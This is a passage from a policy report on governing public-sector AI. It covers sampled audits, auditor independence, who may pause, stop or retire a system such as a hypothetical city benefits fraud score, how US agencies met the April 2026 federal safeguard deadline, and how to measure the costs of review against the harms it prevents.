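New York's list of its AI tools may have similar gaps. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use. Any city that samples from its inventory should therefore also search for unlisted tools, for example in purchasing records and network logs.

### Two proposals from 2026

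Seck designed an AI system for insurance appeals that sorts its own decisions by how much human review they need. A person reviews doubtful decisions before they take effect. Clear decisions take effect at once, and people check 10% of them afterward.

In the test on 11 appeals, the results table shows four decisions going to the sampling queue, although the text counts five. All four were correct. Seck counts ten of the 11 appeals as right, but the table marks a second case, a partial approval, as wrong for all three systems tested. That case and the one Seck counts as wrong both went to a person first. This is encouraging for the sorting, but Seck chose the cases to expose weaknesses that the design was meant to fix. Nobody drew a sample from the queue, so the test provides no evidence about the 10% check.

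Seck gives no reason for choosing 10%, and a fixed percentage is a poor way to set a sample size. An insurer with 50 clear cases a month would check five, and if 5% of its decisions were wrong, it would find no errors in about three months out of four. An insurer with 10,000 would check 1,000, far more than it needs to detect the same error rate. Each would do better to choose the error rate it wants to detect and calculate how many cases it needs to check.

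Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose sampled checks of hospital records that AI has helped to write. A clinician or documentation specialist takes a sample of finished records and compares each factual statement with the evidence in the patient's chart. The checker marks it as supported, unsupported or indeterminate, and then calculates:

unsupported-statement rate = unsupported / (supported + unsupported)

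The hospital sets a limit in advance. If the rate exceeds the limit or keeps rising, the hospital investigates, narrows what the tool may do or pauses it. Smith and Judeh offer no trial data, but the rule has an advantage over most monitoring plans because the hospital decides what it will tolerate before it sees a bad result.

The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital sets it at 2% and checks 500 statements. A tool with a true rate of exactly 2% would average ten unsupported statements per sample, but about one sample in eight would contain 14 or more. Errors also tend to cluster within a record, which makes the results vary more. A hospital could respond to a first breach by drawing a second, larger sample, unless the errors are dangerous enough to act on immediately.

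Checkers could also keep the rate down by marking awkward statements as indeterminate. With 300 supported statements, six unsupported and 94 indeterminate, the rate is 2%. If a third of the indeterminate statements were actually unsupported, the rate would be about 9%. Smith and Judeh want hospitals to report indeterminate statements separately, which would at least make this visible. They also propose a separate measure for omissions, because a note can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out why the doctor was worried.

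### Predictable samples

If the process owner always audits the first five approvals of the month, departments will learn to submit their weakest proposals later in the month. Once the month's approvals are final, someone outside the review office should draw a random sample from the complete list and record how they drew it.

The villages in Olken's experiment changed their behavior because they knew auditors were coming, but auditors were going to visit all of them. If a department knew which 59 approvals the auditors would sample, it could neglect the other 481. The city should therefore announce that it audits and how often, but not which cases it will audit.

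What auditors check can also be predictable, as the extra jobs for officials' relatives suggest. If the city's auditors only ask about personal data, departments will take more care over that answer than over the rest. Auditors could keep a fixed set of questions to compare one year with the next, and add two or three that change without notice.

### Auditors who work for the audited

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor beyond the fee, but the fee is also a financial interest, because the employer may not rehire a harsh auditor for the next year's audit.

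Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and almost all were by the same auditor as before. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These findings suggest that the auditors were lenient but don't prove it. Employers might keep an auditor because switching is inconvenient, and an employer whose tool failed might have dropped the tool or kept the report private.

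In some villages in Olken's experiment, residents also got anonymous comment forms about the road project. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, probably to their supporters, the comments were more favourable and missing spending didn't fall. When schools distributed them, there was some evidence that missing spending fell.

In the city, the chief AI officer should choose the auditor and pay for the work from a central budget. But audits of routing and review quality also test the chief AI officer's own process, so the city's internal auditor or a reviewer borrowed from another city would be better for those.

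### Findings that change nothing

National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that New York City's guidance explicitly says employers don't have to act on a bad audit result. An employer that ignores one still takes a legal risk, because a state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, whatever the employer intended.

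Employers also have a reason to avoid audits. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing one could expose a company to lawsuits that would cost far more than the fine for not having one. Random selection from a complete list avoids this problem because a department can't opt out of an audit.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints. It has since gained a new commissioner and a 36-person research division, and it plans to add 71 more posts, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), so enforcement may become stricter.

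The city can avoid arguing over each result by deciding its response in advance. For the 59 low-tier audits in a year, the rule could be:

- **One or two faults:** the system owners fix them, and auditors check similar tools.
- **Three or more:** the types of tool involved lose their quick approval until a new sample comes back clean.

According to the earlier table, the stricter response would almost never follow if 1% of approvals were faulty, and would nearly always follow if 10% were. At 5%, it would follow little more than half the time, so the city should sample more than 59 approvals if it considers that rate unacceptable. The count also doesn't reflect how serious each fault is. If auditors find a memo assistant writing benefit refusals that nobody checks, somebody should act that day, even if the other 58 approvals are sound.

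## Authority to pause, stop and retire a system

An organisation can spend months deciding who approves a system without deciding who may stop it. If an auditor finds the memo assistant writing benefit refusals that nobody checks, the auditor has to know whom to call, and that person has to be able to turn the assistant off the same day.

Suspicion is enough to justify a pause. The person who orders it only has to believe that keeping the system on for another day is riskier than turning it off, and may turn out to be wrong. Retirement requires stronger evidence because ending a contract and deleting data are hard to undo. If the city could stop the fraud score only by retiring it, managers might argue for weeks while a fault continued to harm claimants. However, if nobody ends a pause, the system is in effect retired without anyone having decided to retire it.

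According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the Small Business Administration had 21 AI uses on an internal list from 2024, and officials said that by March 2025 they had decommissioned, paused or never deployed all of them. The pause was meant to give the agency time to check its uses against new executive orders and the priorities of a new chief information officer. In April 2026, officials were still updating the policies, though the agency had started new AI pilots in the meantime. If the pause had come with a restart date, somebody would have had to decide which of the old uses to bring back.

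### What the power to stop needs

The authority to pause, stop or retire a system needs a named holder. The Chief AI Officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the chief information officer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can each suspend or end AI uses that lack the minimum safeguards, National Law Review reports. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Chief AI Officer and designated officials in its component agencies can require the retirement of uses that break department policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The same officials can also approve uses, so they may have to admit that their own approval was a mistake. The city should let the system owner, the risk accepter and the process owner each stop the fraud score without the others' agreement. Each also needs a deputy, because faults happen during holidays.

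Written triggers spare these people from having to win an argument first. For the fraud score, they could look like this:

| What happens | What stops |
|---|---|
| The score holds a payment before anyone has read the file | The whole score, at once |
| Officers reverse three decisions in a month for the same cause | Flags that rest on that cause |
| Investigators fall more than 50 files behind | New flags, until they catch up |
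| A required test or review is missing on its due date | The whole score, that evening |

A missing test is the hardest trigger to act on, because the system appears to be working and the people who rely on it will ask for another month.

The city also needs a switch that its own staff control, so that it doesn't have to wait for the vendor's support desk to turn the score off. The simplest option is to cut the feed that sends flags to the investigators' queue. Flags already in the queue and payments already on hold would remain, so the procedure has to cover those too. Investigators could set the unread flags aside while a benefits officer reviews the held payments within two days. If an AI agent sends emails, IT staff should revoke its accounts, because otherwise it may continue a half-finished task. Staff should test each switch twice a year.

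Federal rules only weakly require agencies to have a way to stop an AI system. M-25-21, the memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires a fail-safe for high-impact AI only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", which could excuse an agency that has never had one. The AI policy that the IRS (2026) adopted in February repeats an older federal principle that agencies should maintain mechanisms to override or deactivate AI that doesn't perform as intended.

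While the score is switched off, investigators need another way to choose files, such as the checklist they used before. If nobody has used the checklist for two years, newer staff won't know how it works, so the unit could use it one day a month to stay in practice.

Pausing a tool without offering a decent substitute can also push staff towards tools the city doesn't control. At a July 2026 meeting of about 50 people, most from health systems, a moderator asked who would be tempted to use a personal favourite AI tool at work if they could get away with it. Almost everyone raised a hand, DHInsights reported. Nasim Eftekhari, who leads AI at the cancer centre City of Hope, said that telling physicians to stop using a tool works only if the approved one is "as good or better". If the city pauses the memo assistant without a replacement, many employees will probably open a public chatbot.

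Finally, staff who halt a system need protection. An investigator who halts the score makes colleagues' work harder that afternoon and may turn out to be wrong. The city should promise not to discipline anyone for a halt made in good faith, and should judge each halt by what the person knew at the time. It should also count halts, because it approves about 650 systems a year, and a year with no halts would more likely mean that staff are afraid to use the power than that nothing went wrong.

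### Short halts for anyone, longer ones for senior officials

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord. A team leader comes over, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. The city can give its staff a similar power over the fraud score:

| Length of halt | Who can order it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
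| Up to 4 working hours | Any investigator or benefits officer | A call to the system owner |
| Up to 2 working days | System owner or process owner | A written reason, and the old checklist in use |
| Up to 20 working days | Director of benefits | Restart conditions and a date |
| Longer, or retirement | City manager | A choice between restart, narrower use and retirement |

Anyone can order the shortest halt because a false alarm does so little harm. The score flags about ten claims a working day, so four hours without it delays about five flags, and investigators already have other files to read. A real fault could be stopping an honest claimant's rent money, so these halts are worth allowing even if most alarms turn out to be false.

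The city has to decide what happens if nobody senior responds within the four hours. If the score came back on automatically, a manager could override any halt by not responding, but if it stayed off indefinitely, one employee could shut down the programme. The best default for a high-tier system is to stay off while the decision goes up one level, to someone who must make it. The memo assistant can come back on automatically. Each problem should justify only one short halt, so that nobody can keep a system off by repeating halts.

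Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. Its owner usually wants it back and has a growing backlog, so someone else should confirm that it is ready.

### Conditions for restart

The director should write the restart conditions on the day the longer pause begins, before the backlog makes everyone less demanding. Suppose the city paused the score because it flagged people who had recently moved house. The conditions could be:

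- The vendor has found the cause and corrected it.
- The corrected score has run on 59 old files of honest claimants who had moved, and flagged none of them because of the move.
- A benefits officer has reviewed every payment that investigators stopped because of the fault.
- The case reviewer has checked all of this independently of the vendor.

As in the audits, a clean random sample of 59 is good evidence that the fault affects fewer than 5% of such claimants.

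The city could then turn the score on for a tenth of claims for two weeks. That would produce about ten flags, enough to notice if the score is still badly broken but far too few to estimate its error rate. If the city hasn't met the conditions by the restart date, the decision passes to the city manager.

### The federal deadline of April 2026

The largest public test of a stop rule so far began with M-25-21, which gave US agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum safeguards for every high-impact use of AI. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply.

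The memorandum allowed two exceptions. A pilot could go ahead if it was small and short, the agency's Chief AI Officer had certified it, and people could opt out where possible. The officer could also waive one or more safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the safeguard would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not delegate waivers and had to report each one to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

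In September 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services promised that its divisions would stop using any tool that missed the deadline until the tool complied. The department's acting Chief AI Officer would decide whether to grant each high-impact use a waiver, pause it or stop it permanently.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April 2026 what they had done, and compared the answers with their public inventories:

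| Agency | What it did | Did a system stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Four |
| State | Retired one pilot; its two other high-impact uses showed no appeal process | One |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Number not given |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review | Number not given |
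| Energy | Relabelled two deployed Copilot tools as not high-impact | No |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short | No |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory | Unknown |

The VA's result is the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. If the four uses came on top of the 90, the department withdrew about 4% of its deployed high-impact AI and documented the rest. But a completed field doesn't show that the testing was sound. The rule also missed the VA's chat tools for clinical staff, which leaders had never classed as high-impact.

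Energy's relabelling may well have been correct, since Copilot is a general office assistant and few officials would make it a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the new label exempted both tools from the safeguards, and the timing looks suspicious. The Small Business Administration was one of several agencies that reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general called in September for better classification of such uses, FedScoop reported, so the agency's count is hard to rely on.

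Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one that waives the independent review requirement for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed the waiver.

Waivers are probably rare because they take more work than the other ways to avoid a safeguard. A waiver requires the Chief AI Officer's signature, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. An agency that changes a use's label needs a written determination only if the use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, and it can leave a safeguard "in progress" without a signature.

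### What happened after the deadline

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, three months late, listing more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased the safeguard information it had previously entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where the safeguards are mostly optional.

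The department also retired four uses. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated, from one to five, how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. The department gave no reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution could only guess that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. Without a reason, other agencies can't learn from the retirement, and the people who were scored can't tell whether their ratings were wrong.

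A system can keep running without a required document, as happened at the IRS. The agency's inspector general examined five deployed high-impact uses that help the IRS select its work, much as the fraud score selects files. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

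On paper, the IRS is strict about exceptions. Under its policy, a waiver request goes to an assurance team and then a data board before the Treasury's Chief AI Officer decides. But that procedure starts only when someone asks for permission to skip a safeguard. If a team just doesn't complete one, somebody else has to notice and then be willing to turn off a system the agency uses every day. (IRS managers told the inspectors that as of July they had received no implementation guidance from the Treasury.)

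The category that triggers the stop rule is getting narrower. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact. It reasoned that the justification for the decision comes from an official who independently reviews the data and the logic (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). OPM's chief information officer said some agencies had been "overly cautious". That complaint is fair if the official does the review, but a busy official who reads an AI summary of each candidate will often follow it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such tools can weigh heavily on a hiring decision without any of the safeguards. The benefits department could use OPM's reasoning to argue that the fraud score isn't high-impact either.

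Agencies had used the option fairly often even before that memo. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 federal AI uses, of which roughly 430 (12%) were high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies decided they didn't meet the definition.

In September 2026, DHS gave its Chief AI Officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the lack of independent review, public notice or an expiry date. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and consult relevant officials, and the waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. M-25-21's rules on reporting and renewal should therefore still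 apply to the high-impact safeguards. Those rules don't cover prohibitions that DHS set for itself, or national security systems, which the DHS directive covers but M-25-21 doesn't.

The city can make it harder for departments to avoid the rules for stopping a system. A live system should stay under its existing stop rule until the process owner has signed a reason for moving it to a lower tier. Moving a live system back to a pilot should mean turning it off for everyone outside the pilot. On the due date, IT staff should switch off any system whose file is missing a required item and has no waiver for it, without waiting for the department to volunteer.

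### Why public bodies have cancelled systems

Older research suggests that paperwork seldom ends a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden and colleagues, 2022) studied 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled. The most common factor was the agency's own concern about whether the system worked. Campaigners' criticism, press investigations and court cases were also common factors.

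The study covered only the cancelled systems the researchers could find, so controversial cases are probably overrepresented, and it can't show how many bad systems stayed in use. It also predates the spread of generative AI. But it supports giving the city's process owner regular evidence on whether the system works, along with complaints from outside the department. Ineffectiveness was the most common reason for stopping a system, and an agency that never measures effectiveness would have no evidence of it.

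Retiring an AI system isn't unusual in the federal government. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, or some 320, were retired. That figure includes failed tools, pilots that ended on schedule and products that agencies replaced, so it is weak evidence of how well agencies catch harmful systems.

The newer evidence from hospitals is weaker still and mainly concerns what comes before retirement. Leaders at the meeting DHInsights covered could say little about who checks, long after launch, whether a model has drifted or is still worth using. A hospital that doesn't check won't retire a tool until it fails conspicuously or its contract ends. By then, other work may depend on it. One leader described radiology triage tools, which move urgent scans to the top of the list. Each had brought its own physician training, compliance structures and legal exposure for missed notifications. A hospital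 that removes one has to make sure every radiologist knows that urgent scans no longer move to the top.

### When AI developers pause

AI developers face a similar decision before release. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the people who can delay a release are also responsible for revenue.

Suppose a developer delays training its next model by six weeks to improve security but continues its smaller-scale research. It also delays the general release of new models until its misuse filters improve, and waits 14 days before using each new model in its own research.

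If a pause is set for 14 days, anyone can check whether 14 days have passed. A pause "until the filters improve" leaves the company to decide how much improvement is enough, so outsiders would need a published test result to judge whether it had met its own condition.

The training delay might postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because the smaller-scale research continues. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to fix weaknesses that would otherwise carry over into the next model.

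### When stopping does harm

The best objection to making systems easy to stop is that a useful system protects people too. One of the tools DHS retired helped the Coast Guard detect people in distress in the water. If a crew loses a tool like that without a replacement, somebody could drown. M-25-21 allows for this by letting an agency get a waiver from a safeguard that would increase overall risk.

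The city can put rough numbers on the choice for the fraud score. In the earlier examples, investigators stopped 100 payments a month, and appeals and audits together suggested that about 27 of those decisions were wrong and 73 were right. Suppose that with the old checklist, investigators would stop 50 payments a month, 40 of them rightly and 10 wrongly, and that the average payment is $900.

Pausing the score for a month would then let 33 more fraudulent claims continue and spare 17 honest claimants, at a cost of about $30,000, or roughly $1,750 for each claimant spared. An eviction costs a family far more than that, but a payment that arrives three days late may not.

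A narrower stop that turns off only the address flags could do better. Seven of the nine successful appeals came from people who had recently moved. If the same share of all 27 wrong decisions involved a move, this stop would spare about 21 honest claimants. If it also let ten fraudulent claims through, it would cost $9,000, or about $430 for each claimant spared. People who appeal may not be typical of everyone the score gets wrong, so the city should check the estimate of 21 against its audit sample before relying on it.

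This is why the triggers in the table above often stop only part of the score. A complete halt is still right when nobody knows the cause, because the city can't turn off a faulty part it hasn't found. For systems that protect life, staff should start the fallback before switching the system off, unless the system itself is the immediate danger.

The harm from stopping a system is usually easier to see than the harm from continuing to run it. The fraud unit can report within a week how many cases it is missing, while the honest claimants who lost their payments are scattered across the city and most never complain. The person deciding should therefore ask for estimates of both harms, and treat a missing estimate of the harm to claimants as a gap in the evidence.

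### Retiring the fraud score

Suppose the vendor can't correct the address fault during the pause, and the city manager decides to retire the score. The city then has several jobs to do, and their order matters because some destroy evidence that others need.

When the city retires the score, the city manager signs a short statement of the reason. The city publishes the statement in the score's inventory entry, which should stay in the inventory. DHS deleted the entry for one airport-security assistant without explanation, so the public can't tell whether the tool failed or someone was just cleaning up the list. The city also needs to tell investigators the last day of use and what replaces the score, and tell claimants with open cases that an officer will look at their files again.

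**Other teams may depend on the score.** One may have built a monthly report on it, or may use it to decide which claims to pay first. The inventory should list these uses but will probably be incomplete. IT staff can find others by turning the score off for two weeks before deleting anything and seeing who reports a problem.

When the city retires a vendor's system, the contract manager checks the notice period and stops any automatic renewal. The city should get copies of its logs and past scores before its access ends, because a vendor has little reason to help a former customer. The vendor then deletes the city's data and confirms this in writing. A vendor that trained its own model on the data may be unable to remove the data's influence from the model, so the city needs to settle whether the vendor may do this when it signs the contract.

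The city needs to keep the scores, the files behind them and a record of which version of the model was running, at least until the time limits for appeals and lawsuits have passed. It can delete copies that aren't needed for either. If it deletes everything on the system's last day, a claimant who appeals a month later won't be able to find out why the system flagged her.

Turning off the score does nothing for people it has already harmed, so past mistakes also need to be corrected. After a year at the rates above, investigators would have made 324 wrong decisions. Appeals would have corrected 108 of them, leaving about 216 people without money they were owed, all among the 1,056 who never appealed. Reviewing those 1,056 files at an hour each would take one officer more than six months of full-time work. The officer could start with claimants who had recently moved, since most of the known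 mistakes involved people in that group.

Correcting a system's past decisions can cost much more than the system itself. In 2019, Australia stopped using Robodebt, an automated method for calculating welfare debts. The next year, the government said it would repay about A$721 million. The city should estimate its own cost before it announces the retirement and set the money aside, because once the score is gone, the fraud unit will be using its replacement and nobody will have much reason to reopen the old files.

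## Recording what review costs and what it finds

If the city has to repay hundreds of claimants after retiring the fraud score, it will want to know why a 60-hour review didn't prevent the fault. It may also ask whether that year's other 35 high-tier reviews were worth the money. A cost record can help answer both questions, but only if staff fill it in as they work, because a year later they won't remember how long a form took.

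### What goes into the record

For the fraud score, the cost side might look like this:

| Line | What staff enter | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | All time on the case, including meetings | 60 |
| Applicant hours | The department's time on forms, questions and extra tests | 100 |
| Waiting days | Working days from submission to decision, including pauses | 45 |
| Days lost | Waiting days on which the system was otherwise ready to launch | 30 |
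| Value lost to delay | Days lost × net benefit per day | Up to $42,000 |
| Outside fees | Independent tests, legal advice | $5,200 |

The value lost to delay is the hardest line to fill in. At the rates in the previous section, the score would stop 33 more fraudulent payments a month than the old checklist, worth about $30,000, or $1,400 per working day. A delay of 30 working days therefore costs about $42,000. But the same delay spares about 24 honest claimants a wrongly stopped payment, so the net loss is smaller and may even be a gain. The fraud unit will readily supply the $42,000 figure but may not think to count those claimants. M-25-21 requires federal agencies to support the expected benefit of a high-impact use, compared with the existing process, with metrics or qualitative analysis. The city could take its daily figure from a similar document and correct it a few months after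 launch.

Some days of delay can do more harm than others. In the qualitative study *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a consultant described a hospital that got ethics approval for an international trial when the trial was about to close. The hospital withdrew, so it lost the whole project because of the last few weeks of waiting.

The other side of the record covers what review found:

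- **Faults fixed**, counting only changes to the system, its data or its use.
- **Conditions imposed**, with a note of whether the department had already planned them and what they cost to meet.
- **Refusals**, with the reason and whether a better version came back.
- **Withdrawals**, with the department's reason.
- **Later incidents in approved systems**, with a note of whether reviewers had looked at the part that failed.

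Meeting a review's conditions can take more time than the review itself. If one condition is that an investigator reads every file the fraud score flags, and each file takes half an hour, 200 flagged files a month take 100 hours. Investigators also read files under the old checklist, so the record should include only the extra time.

### Methods for measuring the burden

Governments have measured the cost of paperwork for years with the *Standard Cost Model*. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025) gives the EU's version:

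administrative cost = sum of P × Q for new obligations − sum of P × Q for removed obligations

P, the price of one action, is the hourly labour rate, including overheads, multiplied by the hours the action takes. Q is the number of organisations multiplied by how often each must act. Suppose the city adds a question about data sources to its medium-tier form. Answering it takes two hours, staff time costs $80 an hour, and departments submit 144 medium-tier proposals a year. The question costs 80 × 2 × 144, or $23,040 a year. If departments would have done half of that work anyway for their own records, then under the model $11,520 is business as usual and the other $11,520 is the burden of the rule.

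The model is based on a "normally efficient" organisation, so it leaves out the extra day that a parks office needs for its first form. It counts administrative costs, such as keeping a register of emissions, but not the cost of changes to the work itself, such as installing a filter. The formula also has no term for waiting, which may be the largest cost of an AI review.

*Sludge audits* examine the whole experience of getting through a process. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) defined sludge as excessive or unjustified friction and urged institutions to measure theirs regularly. The Australian state of New South Wales turned the idea into a method. The OECD's *Spotting the sludge* describes how auditors there list every action a person takes from finding a service to getting an answer. They estimate how long each action takes, then score the experience against a rubric for that type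 of action, such as gathering documents. They also look for embarrassment, anxiety and barriers that affect some groups more than others.

The method can reveal problems that have nothing to do with scrutiny. Brazilian auditors found that people were abandoning an account-recovery process near the end, when they saw a notice to expect a 48-hour wait, although the real wait was under 30 minutes, according to the OECD's *Reducing friction in public services*. If the city emails every applicant that reviews take up to 80 days, it may be driving away people with a memo assistant whose review would take only five.

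People who give up don't appear in a count of hours. In a study that Sunstein describes, people thought there was about an 80% chance that they would send in a form to claim money, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference. Removing a page that people had to print and sign raised the share who sent it in to about 54%. The city should therefore count the intake forms that staff open but never submit.

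The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* reports that changes to a free-tree programme cut customers' time by 73%, saving the equivalent of $213 per order. In an AI review, a similar saving could come from removing a pointless signature or from removing the question that exposes a bad data source. Friction is sludge only if it is excessive, and nobody can judge that without a record of what the review found. Atzori (2025) argues in *Measuring Administrative Friction* that existing audit models are vague and hard to put into practice.

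### What ethics review of medical research costs

Ethics review resembles AI review in that a committee decides whether a project may go ahead and the applicants bear much of the cost. Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, measured that cost for two of their own Australian hospital studies:

| | Hand hygiene study | Cleaning trial |
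|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 50 | 11 |
| Ethics review bodies | 24 | 11 |
| Research team's hours on approvals | 6,786 | 601 |
| Cost (Australian dollars) | 348,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of the study's budget | 38% | 2% |
| Share of approval time spent on repeat applications | 75% | 90% |

Two hospitals in the hand hygiene study, a survey of nurses, said it needed no ethics application, but one review body demanded 30 paper copies, over 7,000 pages in total, even though it knew another body had already approved the study. In the cleaning trial, approval took from 23 to 229 days depending on the hospital, and the trial couldn't start until every site had approved it.

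The team logged its hours during the cleaning trial but estimated them afterwards for the hand hygiene study. Neither total includes the time of the review bodies or hospital staff, the lead researchers' work on the applications, or fees. Both studies also come from a team that found the process frustrating enough to write about, so they may not be typical.

Review fees are hard to compare even when sites are asked about them. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* surveyed sites for an international clinical study in lower- and middle-income countries. Of 66 sites, 14 reported a cost for ethics review, but only two gave an amount.

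Barnett and colleagues didn't count what the reviews found, although they suspected the repeat applications didn't benefit participants. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* provides some support. It reports that every board eventually approved the protocol for a Canadian quality-improvement project without changes. This is decent evidence that the later boards added little to a low-risk project, but weaker evidence against the first review, because researchers who know a board will read their protocol may fix it beforehand.

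Most of the saving therefore comes from avoiding repeat applications. A quarter of the time on the hand hygiene study went into the original application, which would have cost about A$87,000 on its own, or 10% of the budget. The Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

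### The city's yearly bill

Suppose staff time costs $80 an hour and applicants spend 2 hours on a low-tier proposal, 15 on a medium-tier one and 100 on a high-tier one. Review delays a low-tier tool by 2 days at a cost of $20 a day, a medium-tier tool by 5 days at $100 a day, and a high-tier system by 30 days at $400 a day. (The fraud score is worth more per day than the average high-tier system.) Each high-tier case also needs an independent test costing $5,200.

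| Tier | Cases a year | Reviewers' time | Applicants' time | Delay | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 540 | $43,200 | $86,400 | $21,600 | $0 | $151,200 |
| Medium | 144 | $115,200 | $172,800 | $72,000 | $0 | $360,000 |
| High | 36 | $172,800 | $288,000 | $432,000 | $187,200 | $1,080,000 |
| All | 720 | $331,200 | $547,200 | $525,600 | $187,200 | $1,591,200 |

Reviewers' time makes up only about a fifth of the total. A review office that tracks only its own budget would see $331,200, plus the fees if it pays them, and could add a question to the form without noticing what it costs everyone else. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint about ethics boards, which have strong reasons to reduce risk and few to save applicants' money.

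Suppose the reviews led departments to fix 14 faults in low-tier tools, 36 in medium-tier tools and 54 in high-tier systems. The reviews then cost $10,800, $10,000 and $20,000 per fault fixed, respectively. High-tier reviews cost the most per fault but are not necessarily the worst value, because a fault in the fraud score can stop hundreds of people's payments, while a fault in a memo assistant usually produces a bad memo.

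Averages can also hide waste within a tier. Suppose 360 of the 540 low-tier proposals fit the pre-approved categories described earlier, and only two of the 14 faults were in those 360. Reviewing them cost $100,800, or $50,400 per fault. Reviewing the other 180 cost $50,400 and found 12 faults, at $4,200 each. The city should stop individually reviewing proposals that fit the pre-approved categories and keep reviewing the rest.

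### How much harm would justify the cost?

In a *break-even analysis*, the city calculates how much harm a review would have to prevent to pay for itself, rather than estimating how much it did prevent. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents this as a way for analysts to help officials when they can't put a price on important benefits. The US Office of Management and Budget strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values, according to the *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*.

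For a review step that costs C and leads to F fixed faults:

break-even harm per fault = C / (F × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that someone would have caught the fault anyway before it did harm, for example during a pilot. The answer depends heavily on p:

| Tier | p = 0 | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $10,800 | $21,600 | $54,000 | $216,000 |
| Medium | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
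| High | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The fault that flagged people who had recently moved led investigators to stop about 21 honest claimants' payments a month. At $900 each, that is $18,900 a month before counting any evictions. If nobody else would have caught such faults, high-tier review pays for itself when the average fault does as much harm as this one does in just over a month. If p is 80%, it takes more than five months of such harm, and if p is 95%, about 21 months. (An economist might object that the city keeps the withheld money, so only the evictions, debts and appeals are a net loss. The claimants are still owed it.)

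The city can sometimes measure p. Suppose the independent tests of high-tier systems found 18 faults in a year, at an apparent cost of $10,400 each. The case reviewers had written down 12 of those faults before reading the test reports. The tests therefore found only six faults that the reviewers had missed, at $31,200 each. The city might reasonably keep the test for systems that affect income or housing and drop it for the rest.

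The formula leaves out refusals, which prevent all the harm a system would have done but also lose all its benefits. A body that refuses many good proposals can therefore look efficient on cost per fault. Break-even analysis also requires some idea of the likely harm. If the city can't say whether a typical fault costs $5,000 or $500,000, a threshold of $100,000 doesn't show whether review is worth its cost.

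### Costs are easier to count than prevented harm

The main objection to a cost record is that it will favour cutting review. The city can calculate the cost of review hours to the nearest dollar, but when a reviewer's question keeps a claimant in her home, neither she nor the city knows. A budget committee that sees a cost of $1,591,200 beside 104 faults found may well ask to reduce the cost.

Regulators have the same difficulty. The law review article *Unquantified Benefits* (2016) observes that US agencies must do cost-benefit analysis for major rules but often decline to put a money value on the benefits. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, quotes a warning that such analysis "can even be misleading" when important benefits have no price. Torriti argues that adding the Standard Cost Model to the EU's impact assessments may push policy towards deregulation.

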